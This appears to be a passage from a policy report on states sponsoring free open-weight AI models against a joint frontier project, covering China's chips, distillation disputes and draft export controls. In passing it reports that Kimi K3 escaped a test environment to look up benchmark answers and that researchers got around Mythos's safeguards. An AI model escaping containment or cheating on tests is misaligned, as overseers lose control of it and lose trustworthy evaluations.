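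The state is already replacing some of the private money. The Information found that state investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% of the first. Their share of the second round was roughly $4.3 billion, more than a second-rank lab's total estimated expenses for two years. A sponsor could make such money conditional on publishing. Investor pressure would then matter much less than whether the state could afford the yearly budget.

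### Chips for training and chips for users

A shortage of chips is harder for a government to fix with money. But a sponsor that gives weights away mainly needs a fixed number of chips for training, not the much larger number needed to serve a growing public. If serving 10 million people takes 20,000 chips, serving 100 million takes 200,000, while the lab's training costs stay the same.

A mass-market AI service typically needs ten to a hundred times as many chips for serving as for training, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. A sponsor that publishes weights can leave nearly all of the serving to others, including American cloud companies, which can run the model on Nvidia chips that Chinese labs have trouble buying. American export controls therefore do little to limit how many people outside China can use a spoiler release.

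DeepSeek already works somewhat like this. It uses more than 70% of its computing power for training and less than 30% for serving users, according to *曝 DeepSeek 确定 75 亿美元第二轮融资* (杨, 2026). If it stopped serving users altogether, it could increase its training capacity by at most 43%. Most of the computing power it saves by publishing its models is the extra it would need if everyone who wanted them had to use DeepSeek's own service.

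A lab that served no customers would lose revenue and also usage data, which shows a developer what customers want and where the model fails. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* counts such data among the American labs' advantages, because competitors cannot easily buy or reproduce it. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports Weijin Research's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 was about seven months behind the best Western models. Weijin blamed a shortage of computing power, as well as differences in data quality, training environments and demand from business customers. A sponsor could buy data and build training environments, but it would struggle to reproduce the daily use of a model by thousands of companies.

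#### How many chips would be enough?

The training stock is fixed only for a given model. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion the following year. Spending on computing could rise severalfold as a result.

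In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues wrote that China had only limited access to Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips and was producing weaker substitutes. They put Huawei's Ascend chips at about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. They also cited rumours that only about 30% of the chips from the most advanced production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, worked. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips despite the restrictions, and had used others in Thailand.

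DeepSeek reportedly plans to build a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips. If each did 60% as much work as an H100, the cluster would equal about 96,000 H100s. To grow at the 2.3-fold yearly rate used in the budget estimates, DeepSeek would need about 12 times as much computing power after three years, or about 1.9 million of the same Huawei chips. Better chips would reduce that number. The 60% figure is for running models, and Huawei's chips may compare better or worse in training.

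#### Fewer labs

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that the controls also push Chinese labs to merge or close. Less efficient chips make each training run more expensive, so poorly funded labs run out of money sooner. They think this could help reduce the field from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones.

The controls are probably only part of the cause. Hundreds of companies sell similar models at very low prices, so their number would probably fall anyway, and training costs are also rising in countries without chip controls.

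Consolidation could help a sponsor by putting scarce chips in the hands of its best lab. But the sponsor would lose much of the benefit of labs learning from one another's releases, and there would be less of the competition that has led Chinese labs to publish without being paid to. Open releases could therefore become more expensive at the same time as training does.

### Learning from the leader's answers

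A follower can make up for some of its missing computing power through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's recorded answers. This gives it worked solutions to learn from without repeating all the experiments behind them. Labs also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, which is an accepted practice.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Taboga, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges, and attributed roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Those 3.4 million focused on coding, using software tools and other multi-step work, where Kimi K3 later did especially well.

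If the accusation is true, the companies paid very little for the answers. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, then at $25 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Opus 4.8 in July, all 16 million would have cost about $800,000, which is less than Z.ai spends on research in a day.

The US government's July charge against Moonshot was narrower, alleging only that it had distilled Fable for K3. The official statement, which Kotasthane and colleagues quote, does not set out the evidence. Kratsios described legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation but objected to large-scale covert copying.

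Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that data of this kind went into K3, according to Taboga, who describes the claims as contested and unadjudicated. Kotasthane and colleagues cite as further evidence that K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked. This is fairly weak evidence, because so much text on the internet comes from Claude that a lab could train on some by accident. They also cite an earlier Kimi model, which used software tools in ways that resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Claude models resembled one another. That similarity is harder to dismiss, but it does not show how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

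#### Do copied models fail on long tasks?

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying can take a follower all the way. The follower's model learns from situations that the stronger model got into. In use, it sooner or later makes a mistake that the stronger model did not make, and then has no example of what to do next. If the chance of leaving the stronger model's path at each step is ε (epsilon), the chance of doing so at least once in a task of T steps is

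1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If ε, the chance of leaving the path at each step, is 1%, a model will leave it about 10% of the time on a ten-step task. On a hundred-step task it will do so about 63% of the time, because the chance of staying on the path throughout is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that looks almost as good as the original in a short conversation could therefore do much worse on a day's programming.

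The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk and that what happens at one step does not affect the next. Real tasks are less regular, since some steps are harder than others and one mistake often leads to another. The formula also counts departures, which are not the same as failures. A coding model that breaks a program can run the tests, see the error and fix it. If it recovered from nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of steps would cause lasting trouble, and the risk would fall sharply:

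| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one mistake | Chance of at least one lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A model can learn to recover through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and is rewarded for success. A follower can use this method after distillation, but it needs realistic practice tasks and a lot of computing power, so it again faces the shortage that distillation was supposed to relieve.

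Kimi K3 did not show the weakness that the argument predicts. At release, it ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long business projects that end in spreadsheets, memos and presentations. Moonshot may have relied on distillation less than its accusers think, or its own training may have corrected that weakness. Either way, a rival bloc could not count on copied models failing at valuable work.

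Closed labs can hide or shorten the reasoning behind a model's answers, which makes copying the model through distillation less useful. A customer who wants a contract summarised may not miss the reasoning, but a competitor loses some of the best training material. Taboga treats the long-term value of distillation as an open question.

#### A leader with nothing to copy

A leader that sold no access would give followers no answers to distil. It would also earn nothing from its model, which is less than it would earn against any spoiler release. In the pricing example, a leader facing a free model of quality 80 still makes $5 per potential buyer. Withdrawing from the market would make sense only if the extra lead were worth more than that. A joint project funded by taxes might accept the loss, but one that depends on sales could not sustain it for long.

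A sponsor that relies on distilling the rival's models would have less to copy if its own free models left the rival with too little money to improve. It would then have to pay for more of its own research.

### Which limit would bind first?

Training chips are likely to be the first limit for a sponsor in China's position. DeepSeek raised money easily in October, and Global Times reports that the round was mainly for computing power. The company has also raised its prices while keeping most of its chips for training, as one would expect of a lab with more customers than capacity.

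Private investors could end some open releases sooner, as Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max suggests, but a state willing to pay could replace them. Losing access to American models would probably widen the gap by an unknown amount, but American labs have strong reasons to keep selling.

A sponsor that could freely buy Nvidia's best chips would probably run short of money first, since keeping pace at full price could cost $30 billion in the first year. China could move closer to that position if the US relaxed its export controls or SMIC produced far more working chips.

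## Would the sponsor stop of its own accord?

A sponsor might stop before its money or chips ran out, because a strong free model also helps the sponsor's enemies and leaves the sponsor with nothing to withhold. China's government has not stopped the releases. In October 2026 it proposed export rules that could stop them, but the rules are so mild for open models that they change little for now.

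In June, Washington was able to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable with a single order because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Beijing gave up that power over Kimi K3 by letting the weights be published. At most, it could block the release of the next model.

### The July talks

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026. The Commerce Ministry led the closed-door talks, which included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

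Besides downloads, officials at the talks asked how to limit the transfer of training data abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they also discussed models the companies had not yet released. RANE (2026), citing Reuters, reports two harsher ideas: treating the theft or leak of a company's AI technology as an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups.

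One worry was that models had become good at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break in. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing, and Chinese companies were trying to build their own versions. Washington had issued its June order after Amazon reported that researchers could get around Mythos's safeguards. Z.ai was giving away GLM-5.2, which, according to RANE, was almost as good as Mythos at finding such flaws.

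The companies had good reasons to object to a ban on publishing. Alibaba would lose some of the developers who build on Qwen and then rent Alibaba's cloud, and Moonshot would have to serve every foreign user itself. The Commerce Ministry later said it had listened carefully to the main companies, but did not say what they had told it. Its proposal spared most of the ways they earn money abroad, which suggests that they argued their case well.

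Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, while the talks were still in the news. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, explains this tolerance partly as a hedge against US chip controls and partly as a way to widen the market for Chinese AI chips. Huawei has an obvious interest in widening that market. When Moonshot published K3's successor in November, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run it (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

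### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would ban companies from exporting 14 of the technologies and require a licence to export the other 26.

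The catalogue is an ordinary tool of Chinese trade policy, and the ministries have revised it several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* describes that change as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies.

A large AI model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

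- its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

These thresholds come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the 2-trillion figure.

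Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is over the size limit. It may not be over the limit for training. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model of this design would therefore reach the limit after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

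This leaves out the extra computing that reinforcement learning needs. The two fixed limits will cover more models each year as labs train larger ones. The top-ten test moves with the frontier and identifies the releases that would do a rival the most harm.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data", and of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code. It would require a licence for AI technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry has not explained how it would treat a general-purpose model that can both write malicious code and find flaws.

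#### What the draft leaves alone

The ministry set out the exemptions in answers to reporters, which iFeng published. They depend on how the model reaches its foreign users.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | No licence needed |
| Light version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | No licence needed |
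| New open-weight release | Licence, but automatic |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

The ministry says that a lab could in practice export a new open release as soon as it filed a declaration. A lab that wanted to publish its best model next spring would have to fill in a form, but would have no obvious reason to expect a refusal.

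China's proposed solar rules would similarly restrict the technology for making advanced panels while leaving the panels themselves free to export. This distinction is easy to apply to a closed lab, which sells its model's answers and keeps the weights. It is hard to apply to an open lab, because the weights it releases are both its product and its technology. The automatic licence gets around this problem, but open labs still face a hurdle that closed labs do not.

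#### The duty that already applies

The licensing rules are still a draft, but a separate duty to register took effect on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

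Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists three kinds of transfer that a company must register: selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add others.

The form is poorly suited to an open release, because a lab that uploads its weights to Hugging Face cannot name the recipients or their countries and charges nothing. But the lab is licensing the model to anyone in the world, so the duty to register licences for use abroad probably applies.

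### The first releases under the new rules

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian announced in a post on 22 October that both had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to Stan.

That wording is odd for a registration scheme. The ministry introduced registration partly to learn how much demand there was for exports, and a company should not gain any rights just by supplying information. Either the post exaggerated, or officials are already treating registration as a kind of permission and granted it very quickly.

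Other labs kept publishing model weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day and published the weights on 4 November.

#### Did Moonshot need approval?

Moonshot did not need an export licence, because the rule that would require one was not in force. It probably had to register, since K3.1 Pro is over the size limit and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish their models. Moonshot could have argued that the technology was already public, because its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training. That argument seems weak, since the improvement comes from the extra training and nobody outside could download the result before November.

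It is unclear whether Moonshot registered. TechNode mentions neither registration nor approval in its report on the release, and Yuyuan Tantian's post appeared a day before Moonshot announced the model, too early to settle the matter.

#### The missing hacking data

Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, saying it did not want an open release to extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

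| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By these figures Moonshot did what it promised, because the published model scores below one that anybody could already download, and the uncut version would have scored above it. But the cut removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. The published model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as the one Moonshot released in July.

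The October draft can hardly have prompted the cut, since Moonshot announced a finished model only seven days later. The July talks might have prompted it, as might an embarrassing episode in August, when K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

The ministry stopped taking comments on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights the day after comments closed. But the draft would have given Alibaba an automatic licence to publish them, so the company's commercial reasons explain the decision better than the draft does.

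### Three thresholds

In August, before the draft appeared, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that Beijing would start restricting its best models around late 2028. They argued that restriction would make sense only after three things had happened, roughly in this order:

1. **Few labs are left.** Beijing can coordinate five companies but not seven hundred. The paper considers this consolidation to be under way.
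2. **Foreign users are locked in.** If Beijing acts while users can still leave easily, they will move to other open models and stop renting Chinese cloud services. Once they are tied in, Alibaba could move them from free downloads to paid access. Qwen already accounts for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, but the paper expects real lock-in to take another 12 to 18 months.
3. **Prices are already down.** When American labs have lost most of their pricing power and open models from other countries keep it low, another Chinese release adds almost nothing. The paper does not think this point has come.

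For a spoiler, the third condition means that success removes the reason to continue. The sponsor could stop publishing and leave the work to companies like Meta and Amazon, but it would have to be confident that they would carry on, because the effect of its old releases would fade.

Beijing's leverage would depend on what the paper calls the compensation delay, the time labs elsewhere would need to replace the missing models. A delay of 12 to 18 months would give China real bargaining power, especially over developing countries that had built on its models, but if replacements arrived within a few months, the main effect would be that its users switched to other labs' models.

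The delay would probably be short, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. Even if American companies published less without Chinese competition, the delay would have to be at least four times as long to reach the paper's lower figure.

#### How the forecast compares with the draft

The draft came about two years earlier than predicted, and none of the three conditions was fully met at the time. But it resembles some of the restrictions the paper expected.

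| Predicted restriction | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A licence for models above a size or capability threshold | In the draft, but automatic for open releases |
| Better terms for members of Chinese-led groups | The ministry promises extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| A delay of about six months before weights come out | Not in the draft; Moonshot waited 12 days with K3.1 Pro |
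| Weights that lack some abilities available through the API | Not in the draft; Moonshot cut hacking data from training |

The forecast was right about the likely shape of the rules. Its date could still be right, because no lab is known to have been prevented from releasing a model by these rules. A refused licence, or a long wait for one, would be better evidence of restriction than the existence of an application form.

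The argument about the number of labs looks weaker. Few labs can build models near the frontier, so if Beijing regulates only those models, it does not have to coordinate hundreds of companies. It can leave the other labs alone, as the draft does.

The promise to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would matter more without the automatic licence. If Beijing began refusing licences to non-members, membership could become a way to get the best Chinese models.

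### What could change Beijing's mind?

The paper's three conditions mostly concern when a government would gain from a restriction, but a government can also act out of fear. In August, Webster considered which dangers might lead Beijing to impose one.

He doubts that the danger would be political dissent. A dissident using an open model against the Communist Party would still have to reach people on platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and developers build some political discipline into the weights before release. Officials are probably right to feel they have this under control.

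He found a cyber threat to Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger, but noted that it had evidently not yet been enough. An American and British government assessment had rated the leading Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind. That is compatible with RANE's high opinion of GLM-5.2, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. But if Beijing was calm because the models had weak cyber skills, the jump from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's test in about three months gives it less reason to stay calm.

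Beijing's indecision between openness and control, which Webster saw in Xi's July speech, is not new. In 2014 Xi described development as the foundation of security and security as the precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI commit the state to equal emphasis on both. Beijing has the power to stop a release, so its decision to allow DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 shows only that officials found the risks of those models acceptable, and they could judge a later model differently.

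The October draft fits this reading well. The ministry justified it as a way to keep AI under human control and to encourage open source, and its rules can serve either purpose. Chinese experts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed a third aim, stopping core technology from leaking abroad. If the ministry took that aim seriously, it would find it hard to keep allowing publication of the country's best weights.

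### A licence can also set the date

If the draft takes effect, officials could end the releases by removing the automatic licence for open models. This would be a much smaller step than creating a new system of controls, and the ministry has said it will adjust the catalogue as technology changes.

The same step would give the state its first formal way to decide when a model comes out. At present a lab publishes when it is ready. Officials who could grant or delay a licence could hold back a finished model until a rival was about to launch its own, or approve several on the same day. A release that officials timed this way would meet the first condition for a spoiler, that the state directs it, and probably the third, that it would not otherwise have happened in that form. The application and approval dates would also be evidence of intent, if outsiders ever saw them.

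Delaying a release, however, leaves the model further behind its competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when it came out. If officials had held it for six months while American labs kept improving at the same pace, it would have been about eight months behind, and Amazon's Ergo would already have been the better free model.

A licence also cannot make a lab publish. A company that expected long delays could sell access through an API, which would need no licence. To ensure that strong open models kept appearing, the state would then have to pay for them or order their release.

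## Would a state use this against a joint project, and how could the bloc answer?

A state might well use free models against a joint project if it already had labs near the frontier and could neither join the project on good terms nor outsell it. The bloc could not stop people from downloading the models. Purchasing rules and better services would keep some customers, but the project could be sure of surviving only if its members would pay for training regardless of how much revenue it earned.

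### From private labs to a joint project

Chinese releases have probably lowered some American prices without stopping the labs' growth. A joint project that depended on sales would be easier to hurt than those labs. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% about two weeks after Kimi K3's debut, and ten governments might take longer to agree on a similar cut. After a bad quarter, the project would also have to ask the same ten finance ministries for more money, while a private lab can look for new investors.

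Suppose the ten countries' project costs $30 billion a year and earns $20 billion from sales. The members split the remaining $10 billion equally, so each pays $1 billion. If a free model halves the sales income, each member's bill doubles to $2 billion. If two members then leave, the other eight pay $2.5 billion each, while the two that left use the free model instead.

A project that runs on state budgets has little income to lose, but its members may still ask why they are paying for something that others get free. European governments had a good reason to pay for Galileo, because Washington could have switched GPS off. That reason is weaker here, because the sponsor's model, once downloaded, would also protect a country from another cutoff like the one in June 2026.

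Unlike the free model, the project would still let its members inspect how it trained its models, and they would not depend on the sponsor to publish the next one. These advantages matter less the more members trust the sponsor, and a very good free model might increase that trust.

A sponsor could also time its release for political effect. The members would have to decide every few years whether to pay for new chips, and a strong free model could do more political damage if released a month before that decision than a month after it.

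### Less time to be careful

A lead gives a developer time to test for dangerous behaviour. With a twelve-month lead, the bloc could test for three months and still launch nine months ahead of everyone else. In early December, the best open model was about three months behind the frontier, and the same tests would use up a lead that short.

A lead also gives the people who protect hospitals, banks and power companies time to use a new model to repair their software before attackers have anything similar. Commey models this head start. The defenders benefit fully only if they finish before the model becomes public and before a sophisticated attacker gets an equivalent by other means, such as theft. If defenders finish at an average rate μ (mu) and attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ (lambda), the chance that the defenders win within a window of τ (tau) years is

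μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year, so an attacker needs a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2). If an outsider publishes a comparable model after a year, the defenders have a 64% chance of finishing in time. If it publishes after three months, their chance falls to 35%. In Commey's model the developer chooses the length of the window, but a spoiler release would let the sponsoring state choose it.

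The same formula also supports the opposite case, that withholding hurts defenders. Under Commey's baseline rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers but only 50% of ordinary defenders would have found a substitute after a year without a public release. Publishing would give the AI model to the rest of both groups, so the defenders would gain more. But amateur attackers, who have few other ways of getting such a model, would gain almost its whole value. Whether a release makes the world safer depends on how much damage those amateurs can do, which can't be determined from the formula.

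#### Would the bloc hurry?

A close competitor makes slowing down harder to defend. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him, Donald Trump suggested that slowing down would help China. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, quote him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The United States was ahead at the time, so a lead does not guarantee caution. But a president with a two-year lead would have found that argument harder to make.

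On the other hand, a leader with no hope of profit may hurry less. In the earlier pricing example, raising the leader's quality from 100 to 130 adds $7.50 a month to its profit per potential buyer, until the sponsor publishes a model that closes the gap again. The upgrade earns $90 per potential buyer if that takes a year, but only $22.50 if it takes three months. If the upgrade cost $50 per potential buyer, the project would go ahead if it expected the year-long lead and wait if it expected the shorter one.

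This argument is good for a project that has to cover its own costs, but much weaker if the members care mainly about security, because they would then want the upgrade even at a loss. Francis expects Washington to pay for training if commercial income fails, and to keep the most capable models for the government and its partners. If a bloc reacted the same way, the sponsor would have turned a commercial rival into something closer to a weapons programme, which might race harder than before.

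### The outsider's other options

A state outside the bloc has at least four alternatives to giving weights away. The costs below are based on the earlier estimates of what a sponsor would have to spend.

| Option | Cost to the outsider | Effect on the bloc | Risk to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the project | A share of the bill, and perhaps giving up its own frontier training | Gains money and researchers and loses a competitor | Has little say, or loses access in a later dispute |
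| Race in secret | About $3 billion to $30 billion in the first year, with no sales | Keeps its customers but may lose its lead without knowing it | Theft, discovery, or an accident that no outsider can help with |
| Sell cheaply | Development and serving chips, less the income from sales | Loses customers and has to cut prices | Bans, duties and customers' distrust |
| Give weights away | About $0.7 billion to $30 billion in the first year; much less if labs would publish anyway | Loses pricing power, and its lead over third countries shrinks | Enemies get the model too, and its own labs earn less |
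| Negotiate limits | Little money, but real concessions | Gains time if the deal holds | The bloc cheats, or uses the talks to stay ahead |

Selling cheap access to the model seems like the default choice, because the outsider keeps control of the model and gets some of its money back. Giving the weights away works better when the outsider cannot serve many foreign customers, either because it lacks chips or because those customers won't send it their data. A release also makes more sense if the outsider sells complements, such as electricity or chips. The release has to be cheap, which in practice means that the labs would build the model anyway.

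Joining would often be better still for a country without a strong lab, since it has no models worth releasing. A country with a strong lab might find the terms insulting, especially if it had to stop training its own frontier models, as in Forethought's plan.

An outsider could gain more by threatening to release a model than by releasing it. Once the model was finished, it could offer to hold it back in return for chips, membership or a share of the income. The bloc would have reason to believe the threat, because publishing takes little money or effort. After publishing the weights, the outsider would lose that bargaining power until its next model was ready.

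#### What the US–China talks suggest

The best evidence on negotiation is the dialogue the United States and China set up in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to announcements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

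Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither announcement mentions open weights.

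At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. The US Commerce Department had tightened chip controls that week.

Some supporters of the talks want to keep open models off the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a hidden attempt to hold China back. The paper rejects the most obvious bargain, in which Washington would allow China better chips and China would restrain its open models. It still proposes that experts from the two countries work together to make such models harder to misuse.

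Bureaucracy is another obstacle. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and follow through.

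The two rivals have agreed on little so far, but this record doesn't show that a deal on releases is impossible, because neither side is known to have proposed one. Such a deal would be easier to verify than a limit on training. Anyone could check a promise not to publish a model for six months by looking for the weights online, whereas a secret training run is much harder to find.

### Who else could be a sponsor?

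Several states besides China have paid for open models, but they have not been close enough to the frontier to threaten anybody's prices.

The United Arab Emirates began sponsoring open-weight models early, when the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in 2023. The first licence included a 10% royalty for large commercial users, which the institute soon dropped. In September 2025 a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests limits to what a state can quickly achieve with money. A state that adapts and releases someone else's free model puts little new pressure on a leader that already competes with the original.

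The Emirates could afford to go much further, but their large data centres depend on American chips that the US government licenses. If the United States belonged to the bloc, the Emirates could lose their chip supply over a hostile release.

Switzerland's Apertus, also from September 2025, is a clearer case of public service. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it together with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The Swiss wanted a transparent, multilingual model, and its release seems unlikely to have hurt anyone.

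Other governments that pay for open models would more likely be members of the bloc. The European Union has its EUROPA consortium, and in August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models with chips and data supplied by the state. If members publish good models of their own, they would undercut the joint project's cheaper offerings.

#### The United States as sponsor

The roles could also be reversed, with China leading a group of countries that build a model together and the United States backing free alternatives. The World AI Cooperation Organization has no such project at present. If it started one, the United States would already have a policy of supporting open models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" and promises them a supportive environment. Funding for them has been modest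 so far. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, about half each, to open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle.

American texts are more open about rivalry than Chinese ones. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese models whose first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that America should compete in the open because the country whose models become the world's building blocks will collect the commercial returns and influence standards and security. Wanting the world to build on American models is different from wanting to ruin a Chinese project. Likewise, the committee calls open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence", but making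 countries dependent does not require bankrupting an American lab.

The United States could probably use this strategy more cheaply than anyone else. If the China-led project were three months behind the American frontier, a three-month-old American model would match its best one. If that model's weights were released, cloud companies would offer it at close to cost, and the project would have almost nothing to charge for. American labs would also lose some income, so Washington might have to compensate them or rely on companies like Nvidia that gain when models are free.

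### Keeping the free model out

Governments that restrict foreign AI usually start with their own devices. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices, and in July 2025 the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products in public administration. Both governments were worried about data reaching the Chinese state, but an agency can mostly avoid that problem by running the model on its own servers.

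American proposals reach further. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from countries such as China and Russia, with some exceptions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two newer bills. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to ban models from ten named Chinese companies, and anything substantially derived from them through further training, distillation or merging.

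Covering derived models closes a loophole but is hard to enforce. So many models are derived from Qwen that a supplier may not know whether its own supplier used one. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

A procurement ban also affects private customers, because a software company may not want to maintain one version for the Pentagon and another for everyone else. In the pricing example, suppose a ban keeps the quality-80 model from a quarter of potential buyers, and the leader can charge them separately. The leader's price for that group goes back to $52, and its average profit across all potential buyers rises from $5 to $9.51. But the bloc's own economy would bear the cost of this protection, because the customers covered by the ban would pay almost four times as much as everybody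 else, and fewer than half of them would use AI at all.

#### Pressure on large companies

Banning the weights for everyone would be much harder. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) judges an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the files. Francis agrees, but thinks a government could scare large, heavily regulated companies away from foreign weights, which would keep the most valuable customers for American labs.

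ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, lists options that officials have considered, including procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings, regulatory pressure and adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist. The Entity List mainly controls what Americans may send to a company, so any effect on free downloads would come largely from lawyers advising caution.

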